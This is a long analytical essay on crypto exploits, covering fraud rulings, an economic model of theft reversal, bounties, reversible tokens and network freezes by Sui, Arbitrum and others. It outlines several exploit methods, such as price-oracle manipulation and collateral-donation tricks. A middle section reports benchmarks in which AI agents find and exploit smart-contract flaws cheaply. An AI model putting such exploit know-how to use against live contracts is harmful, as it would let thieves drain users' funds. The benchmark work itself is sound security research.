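Prosecutors cannot revive these charges. The Supreme Court held in 1977 that they cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury has deadlocked, because a successful appeal would mean a second trial. Eisenberg's case differs only because the two juries voted differently, so a higher court may one day review Subramanian's reasoning but will not review Clarke's in this case.

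### When a false statement to a program matters

Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation. A false statement is material if it could influence the recipient's decision, and prosecutors do not have to show that it did. Here the recipient was a program, so Clarke had to ask what the program would do with the statement.

The header with the zeros was false, but Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay did not check them, and it would have released the contents for a correct header too, because it was meant to release them after a signature. The zeros did help the brothers by making the original block invalid. When the relay tried to publish that block, other computers on the network rejected it, which cleared the way for the brothers' version. But the brothers were able to take the money because they saw the contents, and they did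 not need the zeros for that.

Clarke's test is a reasonable way to define lying but a poor way to decide who should keep the money. Under it, the less a program checks, the fewer lies count as fraud, so the law of fraud gives the least protection to the customers of the most careless developers. If the relay had checked the two fields and the brothers had forged values good enough to pass, their false statement would have been material, and they might have gone to prison for taking the same $25 million from the same bots.

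Prosecutors could point to the bait as a second lie, because the brothers placed orders that they meant to replace. This resembles spoofing, which is placing an order that you intend to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Congress banned spoofing on American futures exchanges in 2010, and an appeals court in Chicago has upheld wire fraud convictions for it on the theory that an order implies a genuine wish to trade. Clarke saw no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions and noted that they "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

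An order on Ethereum does not carry the same implied promise as one on a futures exchange, because traders on Ethereum know that others can replace or reorder transactions. This matters more than how the bots' owners behaved. They were in a weak position to complain that they had relied on anyone's good faith, since they had built programs to make a stranger's purchase more expensive and lost because the stranger was setting a trap. But the law normally protects people from fraud even when they are greedy.

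The prosecution's broadest theory was that anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to act as an honest one. Ethereum's technical documents describe how an "honest validator" behaves. Coin Center's *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* took the brothers' side, and the think tank called the prosecution an attempt to "impose a novel and alien code of conduct" on validators, as Aleks reports. The objection has force because Ethereum's designers assumed that some validators would cheat and wrote the program to cope with it. If every departure from the documents were a false statement, a prosecutor could turn a technical standard into criminal law without a vote by any legislature.

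Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, but she did not think this made it fraud. She did not say that the code allowed everything the brothers did, or that they had a right to the money. She wrote that the question was not whether their conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes".

### Other charges and other courts

Clarke and Subramanian held that taking money from a program is not wire fraud if the taker tells no lie that could affect the outcome. This is much narrower than "Code is Law", the headline under which Toon reported the acquittal. The rulings don't bind other judges or cover offenses that don't depend on a lie, such as market manipulation. They also don't stop a civil court from ordering repayment, since a victim can ask a court to undo a mistaken trade even if nobody lied.

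Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer in New York, is the clearest example of an exploiter who was convicted. In July 2022 he fed false price data to the smart contracts of Crema Finance, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, and they paid him about $9 million in trading fees that he had not earned. He then offered to return all but $1.5 million if Crema did not go to the police. A few weeks later he took $3.6 million from Nirvana Finance by buying its token without triggering the price increases that its program was meant to apply. Nirvana offered him $600,000 to return the money, but he asked for $1.4 million. They never agreed, and Nirvana shut down.

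Ahmed pleaded guilty to computer fraud in December 2023 and received three years in prison. The Crema theft would probably satisfy Clarke's test too, because the false prices determined what the program paid. It is less clear whether the Nirvana exploit would, since he seems to have used a flaw in how the program set prices without giving it false information. Because Ahmed pleaded guilty, prosecutors didn't have to prove their theory, and no court examined the difference.

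The case of Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian, may be the next test if he stands trial. In an indictment made public in February 2025, prosecutors in Brooklyn accuse him of taking about $65 million from two platforms, Indexed Finance in 2021 and KyberSwap in 2023. They say he used borrowed tokens to create artificial prices, then made trades designed to make the programs pay out too much. The wire fraud charge faces the same difficulty as Eisenberg's, because a distorted price is still the price the program reads. But prosecutors also accuse him of damaging a protected computer and of attempted extortion, because he allegedly demanded control of KyberSwap in return for half of what he had taken. The extortion charge doesn't depend on whether the code allowed the trades, because a person can break the law by making threats with an asset he lawfully holds.

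French judges reached a result much like Clarke's under different law. In February 2023 a man borrowed from Platypus Finance, a platform on the Avalanche blockchain, and then called its emergency withdrawal function. The function checked that his account was solvent, but not that he had repaid his loan, so it returned his whole deposit while he kept what he had borrowed. He used this to take about $8.5 million of other customers' assets, but accidentally left most of them stuck in a contract of his own. French police arrested him and his brother within days.

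He told the court in Paris that he was an ethical hacker who had meant to return the money for a reward. The judges acquitted both brothers in December 2023. They held that he had not broken into a computer system, because anyone could use the contract, and that he had not committed fraud, because the function he called worked as written. Platypus could still sue him for the money in civil court.

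## How the prospect of reversal changes the incentives to exploit and to take care

The man who exploited Platypus Finance escaped punishment, but he could not spend most of what he had taken. Anyone planning an exploit has to weigh both risks, and a small model puts them together. Let *V* be the prize, *r* the chance that somebody takes it back, *pS* the expected penalty (the chance of punishment times its severity in dollars) and *c* the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Someone who cares only about money attacks if

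(1 − *r*)*V* − *pS* > *c*.

Suppose the prize is $10 million, the expected penalty is $1 million and the cost of finding the flaw is $0.5 million. If nobody can reverse the theft, the exploiter expects to gain $8.5 million. Each increase of ten percentage points in *r* lowers that gain by $1 million, so the attack is profitable in expectation only if *r* is below 85%.

### How often stolen money comes back

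Victims recover far less than that. In 2025 thieves took $4.04 billion in 255 hacks and about 7% of it came back, according to *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026) by Global Ledger, which sells software for tracing stolen coins. In *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, its employees Sypalo and Syrotin (2026) counted another 224 hacks in the first half of 2026. About two-thirds were exploits of contracts, and the rest were mostly other kinds of theft such as phishing. Victims got money back in 16 cases, recovering 10.86% of the $1.32 billion lost, up from 4.6% a year earlier. At the 10.86% rate, the exploiter in the example still expects to clear $7.4 million.

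This average covers very different thieves. Sypalo and Syrotin attribute only four of the 2026 hacks to North Korea, but those four account for 45% of the losses. A hacker whose government protects him has an expected penalty close to zero, so the $10 million attack is profitable for him until *r* reaches 95%.

The figures also leave out attacks that never happened. Suppose 100 contracts have flaws, and thieves know that money stolen from half of them is recovered 90% of the time, and money stolen from the other half only 5% of the time. They attack only the second half. The recovery rate is then 5%, and reversal looks useless even though it has protected 50 contracts. So we cannot tell from a low recovery rate how much reversal deters theft.

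The improvement since 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Victims and investigators may have become better at recovering money, or more of the thieves may have been the kind who give it back. Hacks became public after 17.7 hours on average, down from 37.2, but Sypalo and Syrotin say that this alone does not prove faster disclosure caused the recoveries. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare attempted attacks on similar contracts with and without a reversal mechanism, which they can't do using only lists of disclosed hacks.

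### The bargain after a theft

Once a thief has the money, what he spent finding the flaw no longer affects his choice. If returning the money ends the threat of punishment, he will return it for any bounty larger than (1 − *r*)*V* − *pS*. By agreeing to a bounty, the owner gives up a chance *r* of recovering everything without one, so she will pay at most (1 − *r*)*V*.

| Chance of reversal | Gain expected from attacking, without a bounty | Least the thief accepts | Most the owner pays |
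|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8.5m | $9m | $10m |
| 30% | $5.5m | $6m | $7m |
| 60% | $2.5m | $3m | $4m |
| 85% | $0 | $0.5m | $1.5m |

The gap between the last two columns is always $1 million, which is the expected penalty. The two sides have something to bargain over only because a deal spares the thief that penalty. The gap closes if the victims can't protect the thief from the penalty, as Mango's voters could not for Eisenberg, or if the thief never feared punishment. In practice there is some extra room to bargain, because stolen coins are worth less to someone who has to launder them.

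A thief who expects a deal will take it into account when deciding whether to attack. If the two sides split the difference, he gets $0.5 million more than he could expect from running. At *r* = 88%, running would bring him $0.2 million, which doesn't cover the cost of finding the flaw, so he would leave the contract alone without a deal. A bounty of $0.7 million makes the attack worthwhile. With bargaining, the attack pays until *r* reaches 90%.

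This is the same problem as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. After a theft, the owner does best to pay, but owners as a group would do better if thieves believed that no owner would ever pay.

Many owners do pay bounties to recover stolen funds. Sypalo and Syrotin report that in 2026 the attackers of Resolv Labs, TAC and Rhea Finance each kept a bounty of roughly 10% and returned the rest. In the example, a thief accepts $1 million only if he thinks the chance of reversal is at least 80%, or if he thinks it is 30% and expects a penalty of at least $6 million. Thieves who settle for 10% are therefore probably more frightened than most, or worse at laundering, so their behavior is weak evidence of what other thieves would accept.

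### Why two hackers gave the money back

On 13 March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from Euler, a lending platform. Euler Labs, the company that developed it, later published its co-founder's account of the next three weeks. The day after the theft, the company demanded that the attacker return 90% of the money within 24 hours, and threatened to offer $1 million for information leading to his arrest if he didn't. This made sense as a way of raising *pS*, though critics thought it too aggressive. The company also said almost nothing in public, to keep him anxious.

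At first the Euler hacker seemed to intend to keep the money. He sent some ether to a mixer, a service that hides where coins came from, and 100 ether to an address linked to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Euler Labs says Lazarus then tried to trick him into exposing his private key, so he also had to worry about other thieves. He returned 3,000 ether on 18 March, 51,000 a week later and the last large sums on 3 April, by which time the company had withdrawn its offer to let him keep 10%. The Block's *Euler hacker returns $31 million, marking end to ‘recoverable funds’* put the total returned at over $177 million, which is what victims could have expected if he had kept the bounty originally offered. Euler Labs puts it at about $240 million, citing a rise in the price of ether during the talks.

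The attacker wrote that he had delayed only for his own safety, which fits the idea that he acted out of fear of punishment. He also told the co-founder that he had not really considered claiming Euler's bug bounty and that the attack had been hypothetical for him until the last minute. If that is true, a larger bounty or a better chance of reversal would have made little difference beforehand. But he was asking for forgiveness when he said this, so he had reason to play down any planning.

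The other famous return is harder to explain with money. In August 2021 a hacker took $610 million from the cryptocurrency platform Poly Network, which offered a bounty of $500,000, according to Reuters' *Crypto platform Poly Network rewards hacker with $500,000* (2021). The bounty was less than a tenth of one percent of the amount taken. Poly also wrote that "you will not be accountable for this incident", but CoinMarketCap's *Poly Network Promises No Prosecution After $612M Hacker Returns Funds* pointed out that this promise could not stop the police from bringing charges. Fortune (2021) reported that the hacker returned nearly everything and said that they would not claim the bounty.

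Silicon UK's *Poly Network Hacker Offered $500,000 To Return Stolen Tokens* reports that the hacker claimed to have done it "for fun" and to make Poly improve its security. Tether, which issues a digital dollar, had frozen $33.4 million of the stolen money. Blockworks' *Poly Network Hacker Returns $600 Million, Offered $500,000 Bug Bounty* says experts disagreed over whether this was an ethical hacker or a thief who found the sum too large to launder. Both would have returned the money, so we can't tell from this case alone which it was. An ethical hacker would have returned any amount, but a thief who gave up because laundering was hard might well have kept a smaller sum.

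### Rewards for finders and rescuers

Someone who finds a flaw can report it for a bounty offered in advance or exploit it. Euler's bounty was $1 million, which the company says was more than other leading platforms offered. Even with a 90% chance of reversal, a finder who stole $197 million could expect to keep $19.7 million on average, so a purely selfish one would have reported the flaw only if he expected a penalty of more than $18.7 million. Bounties therefore work mainly on people who are honest or cautious. The custom of settling at 10% also gives a finder a reason to steal first and negotiate afterwards, since 10% of the stolen funds would have been almost twenty times Euler's bounty.

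Honest hackers sometimes drain a contract to save the money in it, as they did with The DAO. In August 2022, more than 300 accounts drained over $186 million from Nomad, a service for moving coins between blockchains. The non-profit Security Alliance reports in *Safe Harbor* (2024) that people who had taken money to protect it returned $38.8 million. Until the money is returned, though, a rescue looks exactly like a theft, and the rescuer risks prosecution.

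The alliance therefore drew up an agreement in which a platform gives rescuers permission beforehand. Under the terms on its *Safe Harbor* project page, rescuers must return the money within 72 hours and receive 10% of it, up to $1 million. By 2026, 29 platforms with more than $20 billion in assets had signed up. Advance permission protects rescuers better than later forgiveness, because a rescue that the platform has authorized may not be a crime. Because of the cap, rescuing $197 million earns $1 million, the same as Euler's bug bounty, so the terms don't reward people for waiting until a flaw becomes a disaster.

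Security Alliance's *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor* limits the permission to active exploits, though a dishonest finder could perhaps start one anonymously and then collect a reward for rescuing the remaining funds. At *r* = 30%, a rescuer holding $10 million would still expect to gain $6 million by running off with it, compared with $1 million by returning it. The agreement gives honest people less reason to stand by during an exploit, but it won't turn thieves into rescuers.

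Some rescuers are bots that copy any profitable pending transaction and try to execute it first. In July 2023 one of them beat attackers to $5.4 million from the exchange Curve, and its anonymous owner gave the money back, according to Fortune (2023). Another bot copied the first transaction of the Euler attack and got $8.8 million. Its owner wanted to return the money, but the copied program sent it to the attacker's address and could not send it anywhere else.

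### Tokens with a dispute window

In 2018 Buterin suggested that somebody issue a reversible version of ether. In *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022) designed reversible versions of Ethereum's two main kinds of token, interchangeable coins and unique items such as digital artworks. An earlier proposal had let the sender recall a payment at any time within 30 days, so a customer could hire someone, wait for the work and then take the money back. The 2022 design requires evidence and a decision by judges to reverse a transfer.

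A victim has about four days to ask for a freeze and must put down a deposit, which she loses if the judges reject the request. The system picks the judges at random from a large pool and pays them the same however they vote. They have a day or two to decide on the freeze, and then weeks or months to decide whether to return the tokens.

The program freezes stolen coins even after they have moved to other accounts. If a thief takes 100 coins, keeps 50 and sends 25 to each of two other accounts, the program freezes all three amounts. Sometimes there is no single right answer. Suppose an account holds ten coins of its own, receives ten stolen ones, pays ten to a shop and later pays ten to a landlord. The program freezes the landlord's coins and not the shop's. Wang and colleagues concede that another choice would be just as correct, but they prove that their method always freezes the full stolen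 amount unless somebody has destroyed coins in the meantime or an earlier freeze is in force.

A freeze that follows the coins can catch stolen money even after the thief has moved it. In 2025 the fastest thief moved the money within two seconds, and in about 76% of hacks it had moved before the public knew. Global Ledger found that stolen money took 5.2 days on average to reach a mixer or an exchange, while public disclosure took about 36 hours. A four-day window would still have been open at disclosure, but a 24-hour window, the designers' example in a later paper, would have been too short unless the victim noticed the theft before the public did.

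Even with a good tracing method, an exploit can be reversed only if the victim notices in time, the coins are still recoverable and the judges agree. If each of these three conditions is met 95% of the time, the chance of reversal is 86%, just enough to make the $10 million attack unprofitable. At 90% each, the chance falls to 73% and the attack becomes profitable again.

Until the reversal window closes, an honest user who swaps ordinary ether for a reversible token can't be sure of keeping the token, so he will delay handing over the ether. Users can swap two reversible tokens immediately, since each side could reverse if the other did. Wang and colleagues expect this to lead more and more tokens to become reversible.

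Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) predict in *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens*, a follow-up with the digital-dollar company Circle, that lending platforms and exchanges would probably refuse tokens still open to dispute. Waiting a day for $1,000 costs 14 cents at 5% interest, but can cost much more if the owner needs the money that day to keep a lender from seizing her collateral. They propose a pool that buys such tokens at a discount. The pool pays 60 cents on the dollar if its advisers see a 40% risk of reversal, and nearly the full value to a customer with a clean history.

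A thief could try to get a good rating just before the theft and use it just after. The design prevents this by cancelling a rating as soon as any money enters or leaves the account. Neither paper tests whether thieves would stay away.

### Who pays for the audit

The prospect of reversal can also make the owner less careful. Suppose an audit costs $0.4 million and cuts the chance of a $10 million theft from 10% to 5%. If stolen money is never returned, the audit saves the owner $0.5 million on average, so she buys it. If there is a 30% chance of reversal, she expects to lose only $7 million from each theft. The audit then saves her $0.35 million on average, which is less than it costs, so she doesn't buy it.

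A reversal may also harm people who had nothing to do with the theft, like the landlord with the frozen coins. If each successful reversal costs such outsiders $4 million, the audit saves them 5% × 30% × $4 million, or $0.06 million. In total, the audit saves $0.41 million, slightly more than it costs, but the owner pays for the whole audit and gets only part of the benefit.

| Chance of reversal | Owner saves | Outsiders save | Total saved | Owner buys the $0.4m audit? |
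|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.50m | $0 | $0.50m | Yes |
| 11% | $0.445m | $0.022m | $0.467m | Yes |
| 30% | $0.35m | $0.06m | $0.41m | No, but it would be worth it |
| 50% | $0.25m | $0.10m | $0.35m | No, and it would not be worth it |

If the chance of reversal matched the recovery rate of early 2026, about 11%, the owner would still buy the audit. She stops buying it at 20%, but the thief keeps attacking until the chance reaches 85%. A moderate chance of reversal can therefore weaken care without deterring theft. The audit is worth its price to everyone together up to a 33% chance, so between 20% and 33% the owner skips an audit that is worth buying. Making her compensate outsiders for each reversal would solve the problem in this example, because the audit would then save her as much as it saves everyone together. Charging an exchange for cancelling trades is the same remedy.

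The example also assumes that the owner bears the whole loss. If customers bear half of it, an audit saves her at most $0.25 million even when outputs are final, so she never buys one.

The incentives to take care at Euler were about as good as a contract can make them, but the repair of a small flaw still opened a much larger one. Euler had commissioned more audits than was usual and held $10 million of insurance. In 2022 an honest hacker reported the small flaw through its bounty program, and the company wrote a patch. The firm that audited the patch was also Euler's insurer, so it stood to pay $10 million for a mistake. The firm still missed that a new function let users give away their collateral and did not check that they could still cover their loans. The attacker gave away enough to make his own account insolvent, then used another account to collect the bonus that Euler paid for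 closing insolvent accounts. The bonus was worth more than the collateral he had given away.

### When searching for flaws becomes cheap

AI agents are now lowering *c*. In late 2025, Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, tested agents in simulation on 405 contracts that people had exploited. To rule out answers learned in training, they looked separately at exploits that took place after a model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 such exploits. The money the best models could take doubled every 1.3 months over the year, although two contracts accounted for 92% of the final total.

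The researchers then had two models search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and each model found two new ones. A single attempt with GPT-5 cost $1.22, but it took about 1,400 attempts to find each flaw, which brought the cost per flaw to $1,738. The exploits were worth an average of $1,847 each, for a profit of $109 if there was no risk of punishment. A 6% chance of reversal would have eliminated that profit. But the number of tokens (the units of text that models are billed for) needed for a successful exploit had fallen by 70% over four generations of Claude. If the cost of finding a flaw fell as much, the same attack would be profitable until *r* reached 72%.

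Both flaws were real. An anonymous rescuer emptied one contract and returned the money to its owners. Nobody could reach the other contract's developer. Four days after the model found the flaw in that contract, a thief found it independently and took about $1,000.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes as a test of finding, fixing and exploiting serious flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of them, while the best model at finding them, Claude Opus 4.6, found 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. When the project began, the best models had exploited under 20% of the most serious ones, a Paradigm partner said in Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*. The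 auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that at least four of the supposedly serious flaws could not be exploited in practice, but that is too few in a set of about 120 to change the results much.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents on copies of real blockchains from just before past attacks. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million across 200 cases at a cost of $2.39 per case. That cost is only part of *c*, because the researchers told the agents which function was flawed and how. Finding a flawed contract among sound ones costs far more than attacking it. These models are months old, so both costs are probably lower now.

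Cheaper search reduces the protection of small contracts much more than that of large ones. If *c* drops from $0.5 million to $1,738, the $10 million attack pays until *r* reaches 90% instead of 85%. Nobody would spend $0.5 million to steal $100,000, but at $1,738 a thief beyond the reach of the law would do it unless the chance of reversal were above 98%. Small thefts are also less likely to be reversed. Half of the real exploits that Huang and colleagues collected earned $49,000 or less, so many human attackers must already have found their flaws cheaply.

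Owners can run the same agents. At *r* = 30%, the owner in the example would pay up to $0.35 million for an audit that halves her risk, and an AI search costs a few dollars. But she then has to repair the flaws it finds, and the agents are worse at repairing flaws than at finding them. GPT-5.5 produced a working repair in only 23.4% of the cases in Huang and colleagues' repair test. Only 153 of the 541 exploited contracts in their collection were designed to let anyone replace the code. Owners of the others have to find flaws before launch, while thieves can run each new model against those contracts for as long as the contracts hold money.

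## Whether a power to reverse can be kept narrow

When nobody can replace a contract's code in time, its users can only hope that somebody stops the money after a thief has taken it. The operators of several networks can do that, and did so on a large scale in 2025 and 2026.

Few people object to stopping a thief, but critics worry about how the power to do so will be used once everyone knows it exists. After one freeze, Michael Egorov of the exchange Curve said that a network whose council can freeze anyone is "not neutral infrastructure". *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026) describes the fear that a power used today against a North Korean hacking group could be used tomorrow against a dissident or whoever the next subpoena names. If the critics are right, we should see the power increasingly used in cases other than plain theft, and its holders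 starting to serve themselves or obey outsiders.

### Sui: a freeze first, a vote afterwards

On 22 May 2025, somebody exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui network, and took about $220 million. The thief moved about $60 million to Ethereum before anyone could react. The rest stayed on Sui, where a transaction needs approval from validators holding more than two-thirds of the stake (the coins backing each validator, which determine its voting weight). Within hours, enough validators set their software to ignore transactions from the thief's two addresses, which froze about $162 million. After the theft from The DAO, Ethereum's miners, who then did the job of validators, dropped a similar freeze because attackers could have made them run computations without paying fees. Sui's validators didn't face that problem because checking who sent a transaction takes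 very little computation.

Validators had frozen the stolen money by ignoring the thief's transactions, but this could not return it. Cetus therefore asked them to approve a software upgrade that would move the money without the thief's signature. Under the rules in the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025), validators had up to seven days to vote, and their votes were weighted by stake. To pass, the upgrade needed validators with more than half the total stake to vote yes or no, and more stake voting yes than no. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed early.

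The upgrade itself was unusually narrow. It let another address act as the thief in only two transactions, one for each of the thief's addresses. It identified each transaction by its digest, a short code computed from the transaction's contents. Changing the amount or the recipient would have changed the digest, and validators would have rejected the transaction.

The Foundation left its own stake out of the count, and had good reason to, because it was lending Cetus money for the rescue. But the recovered money went to a wallet that needed four of six keys, and the Foundation, Cetus and the auditing firm OtterSec each held two. OtterSec was supposed to check each payment against Cetus's published plan, and the Foundation was to sign only if another signer could not. Any two of the three could still move the money, so Cetus and the Foundation could have overruled OtterSec. They had no obvious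 reason to, and Cetus reopened on 8 June after restoring most of its customers' deposits.

Still, the rules for the vote came after the theft, and nobody voted on the freeze. Validators kept $162 million frozen on their own judgment for five days before voting began.

### Arbitrum: acting as the thief

Arbitrum processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results on Ethereum. In April 2026, part of the money from an attack on KelpDAO was hidden on Arbitrum. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have deposited to earn rewards.

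Kelp relied on a single verifier to check messages from other blockchains. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Travers Smith, explains that on 18 April attackers got this verifier to approve a false message that the necessary backing was in place. They received 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, and used it as collateral to borrow about $236 million of real ether, much of it from the lending platform Aave. They moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to an address on Arbitrum.

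Arbitrum has a Security Council of twelve people, and any nine can change its core contracts immediately. One of these contracts, the Inbox, passes instructions from Ethereum to Arbitrum. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the Inbox with a version that let it send instructions in another sender's name. It then sent an instruction in the thief's name to transfer the ether to a frozen address and restored the old version, all in one Ethereum transaction. Only a vote by holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB, can release the ether.

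The council's notice dates the transfer to 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21 April, which must be a mistake. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared almost 23 hours earlier, at 12:26 a.m. that day. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the time as 11:26 p.m. on 20 April, citing Arbitrum's announcement. It was already 21 April in universal time, so whoever wrote the notice probably combined the New York hour with the universal date.

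Either way, the council took more than two days. One member described "countless hours of debates", and the council said that law enforcement had given it information about the attacker's identity. The council could still act after that delay only because the thieves had not moved the ether. By the next morning they were converting some of their other money into bitcoin.

Most respondents to the council's notice welcomed the freeze, but several asked when it could happen again. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the ability to impersonate an address "is not scoped to recovery". Nine people can rewrite the Inbox and so act as any user, and respondents complained that there were no published criteria for when they might do so.

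In practice the council has kept its use of the power fairly narrow since then. In May it used its emergency power to repair a flaw in the contracts that run Arbitrum's governance, as a later Arbitrum Foundation notice, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains. No funds were at risk. In October it again froze stolen money, taken from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that it used the same impersonation method. It froze less this time, about $31 million, and acted within about a day, so freezing is becoming easier for it. But both freezes followed very large thefts that investigators linked to North Korea, and nothing so far suggests that the council has targeted anyone else.

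### The creditors arrive

The critics' prediction about outsiders was more accurate. On 1 May the law firm Gerstein Harrow served a restraining notice on Arbitrum's token holders as a group. The firm represented people who had won American court judgments against North Korea and Iran over terrorism, in some cases decades ago, but had never been paid. Because public reports blamed the Kelp attack on the North Korean group Lazarus, the firm argued that the frozen ether was North Korean property and that its clients could collect it.

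A week later the token holders voted to send the ether to DeFi United, a group raising money to cover the losses at Kelp and Aave. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports 90.96% support, with about 9% abstaining. It also describes Arbitrum as set to become the group's largest "donor", though the money was stolen from other people.

Aave's company asked the federal court in Manhattan to cancel the restraint, arguing that the link to Lazarus was speculation and that, even if it were true, a thief who briefly holds stolen assets does not own them. Judge Margaret Garnett did not decide either point. According to yyctrader, in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, she ruled that the token holders could vote and transfer the ether to Aave, and that nobody who took part would violate the notice. In return,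 Aave agreed to obey the notice as if the creditors had served it on Aave directly, so their claim would follow the ether. Garnett also left open Aave's demand for a $300 million bond. No ruling on who owns the ether appears to have followed.

The creditors' case has some basis. The attackers took rsETH from Kelp and borrowed the ether against it, and a borrower normally owns the money he borrows. A lender deceived by fraud can usually cancel the loan and reclaim the money, which would favor Aave's customers, but that argument takes more steps than an owner's claim to a stolen car.

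Before the freeze, legal action would have been pointless because the creditors could not have collected from an anonymous hacker with a private key. Once the ether sat at an address that known people controlled, the creditors had someone to serve with legal papers. In 2016, Arvicco expected subpoenas to follow the fork for much the same reason.

An English court has already relied on such control. After thieves took about $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in 2022, some of the money ended up in Oasis, a lending application. Travers Smith recounts that the High Court ordered the company behind Oasis to use a known weakness in its contracts to move the assets back. The company had apparently never meant to have that ability, but having it was enough for the court to order its use. In *Tulip Trading*, a separate case about lost bitcoin, the Court of Appeal considered whether developers might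 owe duties to owners. On Travers Smith's reading, the answer depends on how much control the developers have in practice.

An override power can widen without its holders deciding to widen it. Even if the members of Arbitrum's council are scrupulous, a judge can order them to use the power for a purpose they would not have chosen.

### Hyperliquid settles a trade in its own favor

The clearest example of self-interest came a year earlier from Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetual futures that runs on its own blockchain. Users can deposit money in a shared vault that trades with customers and takes over the positions of those who run out of collateral.

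On 26 March 2025 a trader sold short about 400 million futures on JELLY, a thinly traded token, at just under one cent each. Other accounts bet on a rise, and somebody bought JELLY on outside exchanges to push the price up. This was close to what Eisenberg did at Mango, except that here the losing account was used to do the damage. When its collateral ran out, the vault took over its short position and the losses that came with it. The vault was down about $12 million at a price of four cents and would have been down $16 million at five.

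Hyperliquid's validators removed JELLY from the exchange the same day. They settled the futures at 0.95 cents, the price at which the short position had begun, instead of the four or five cents at which JELLY was trading on outside markets. The vault finished with a profit of about $700,000. Hyperliquid's foundation promised to refund other customers who had bet on a rise, except accounts it had flagged as suspicious.

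The validators had a decent argument for stepping in. Somebody had manipulated the price, and paying him in full would have rewarded him with other users' savings. But they had no rule for choosing a new price. An average of prices from before the manipulation might have been defensible if Hyperliquid had published the formula beforehand. Instead, people who depended on the exchange's success picked a price that turned its own vault's loss into a gain. Validators run by the foundation had held most of the voting weight earlier that year, so the vote was not much of a check.

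Hyperliquid later limited how much of the vault's money a failed position could put at risk, tied the size of bets to the size of a token's market, and put decisions to remove tokens to a vote on the blockchain. The first two changes probably matter more than the third, because they make it less likely that anyone will have to choose a price in a hurry.

### When the thief gets the keys

Attackers can also steal a power to override. On 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the Kelp attack, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, through Drift's own security council.

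Travers Smith describes how the attackers posed as a trading firm, met people who worked on Drift at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to look respectable. Eventually they obtained the equivalent of a blank check, signed in advance by the council. They inflated the price of a worthless token, then used the council's approval to list it as collateral and to remove the limits on withdrawals. Then they made 31 withdrawals in twelve minutes. Drift's governance decisions took effect immediately, so nobody had a chance to object.

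The Cetus vote and Arbitrum's two freezes together stopped about $264 million. Drift lost more than that through one council's powers, though nobody has suggested that the council's members were dishonest. The comparison is incomplete because it leaves out what such councils protect by repairing flaws before anyone exploits them, which nobody can measure. But it counts against the idea that a council is harmless as long as its members are honest.

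### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves emptied Binance's online wallets of about $6.3 billion, after an engineer fell for a fake job offer. American authorities blamed North Korea. The thieves took 192 different tokens on eleven networks, so the theft tested many override powers at once.

Companies that issue tokens reacted fastest. Tether and Circle issue the two biggest stablecoins, tokens that each company promises to redeem for a dollar, and their contracts let them block any address. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that issuers blocked the thieves' balances within an hour. In all, about $2.85 billion was frozen, according to Varghese, in *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*. Tether and Circle froze $2.7 billion of this, and Ripple and World Liberty Financial were among the others. Arbitrum's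 council froze about 1% of the total. People argue far more about the council, perhaps because, as Travers Smith suggests, users expect an issuer to be able to freeze its own coin but think of a network as infrastructure.

Nobody could do the same with bitcoin, which has no issuer and no council. The thieves plainly knew this. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), links to its earlier report that they had swapped about 80% of the stolen SOL, Solana's currency, for bitcoin through THORChain, a service for trading between blockchains. THORChain's operators can halt it, so letting such swaps through is partly a choice. After an earlier North Korean theft, from the exchange Bybit in 2025, some operators voted to stop trading in ether, and others overturned the halt within minutes.

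Thompson (2026) reports in *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* that by early December, court orders that no company could carry out covered wallets holding about 21,543 bitcoin, then worth about $1.3 billion. Nineteen of the wallets held 85% of the bitcoin. Binance sent the wallets notices in English, Korean and Chinese inside small bitcoin transactions. The notices cannot move the coins, but they may be useful later because an exchange that accepts the coins will find it harder to plead ignorance.

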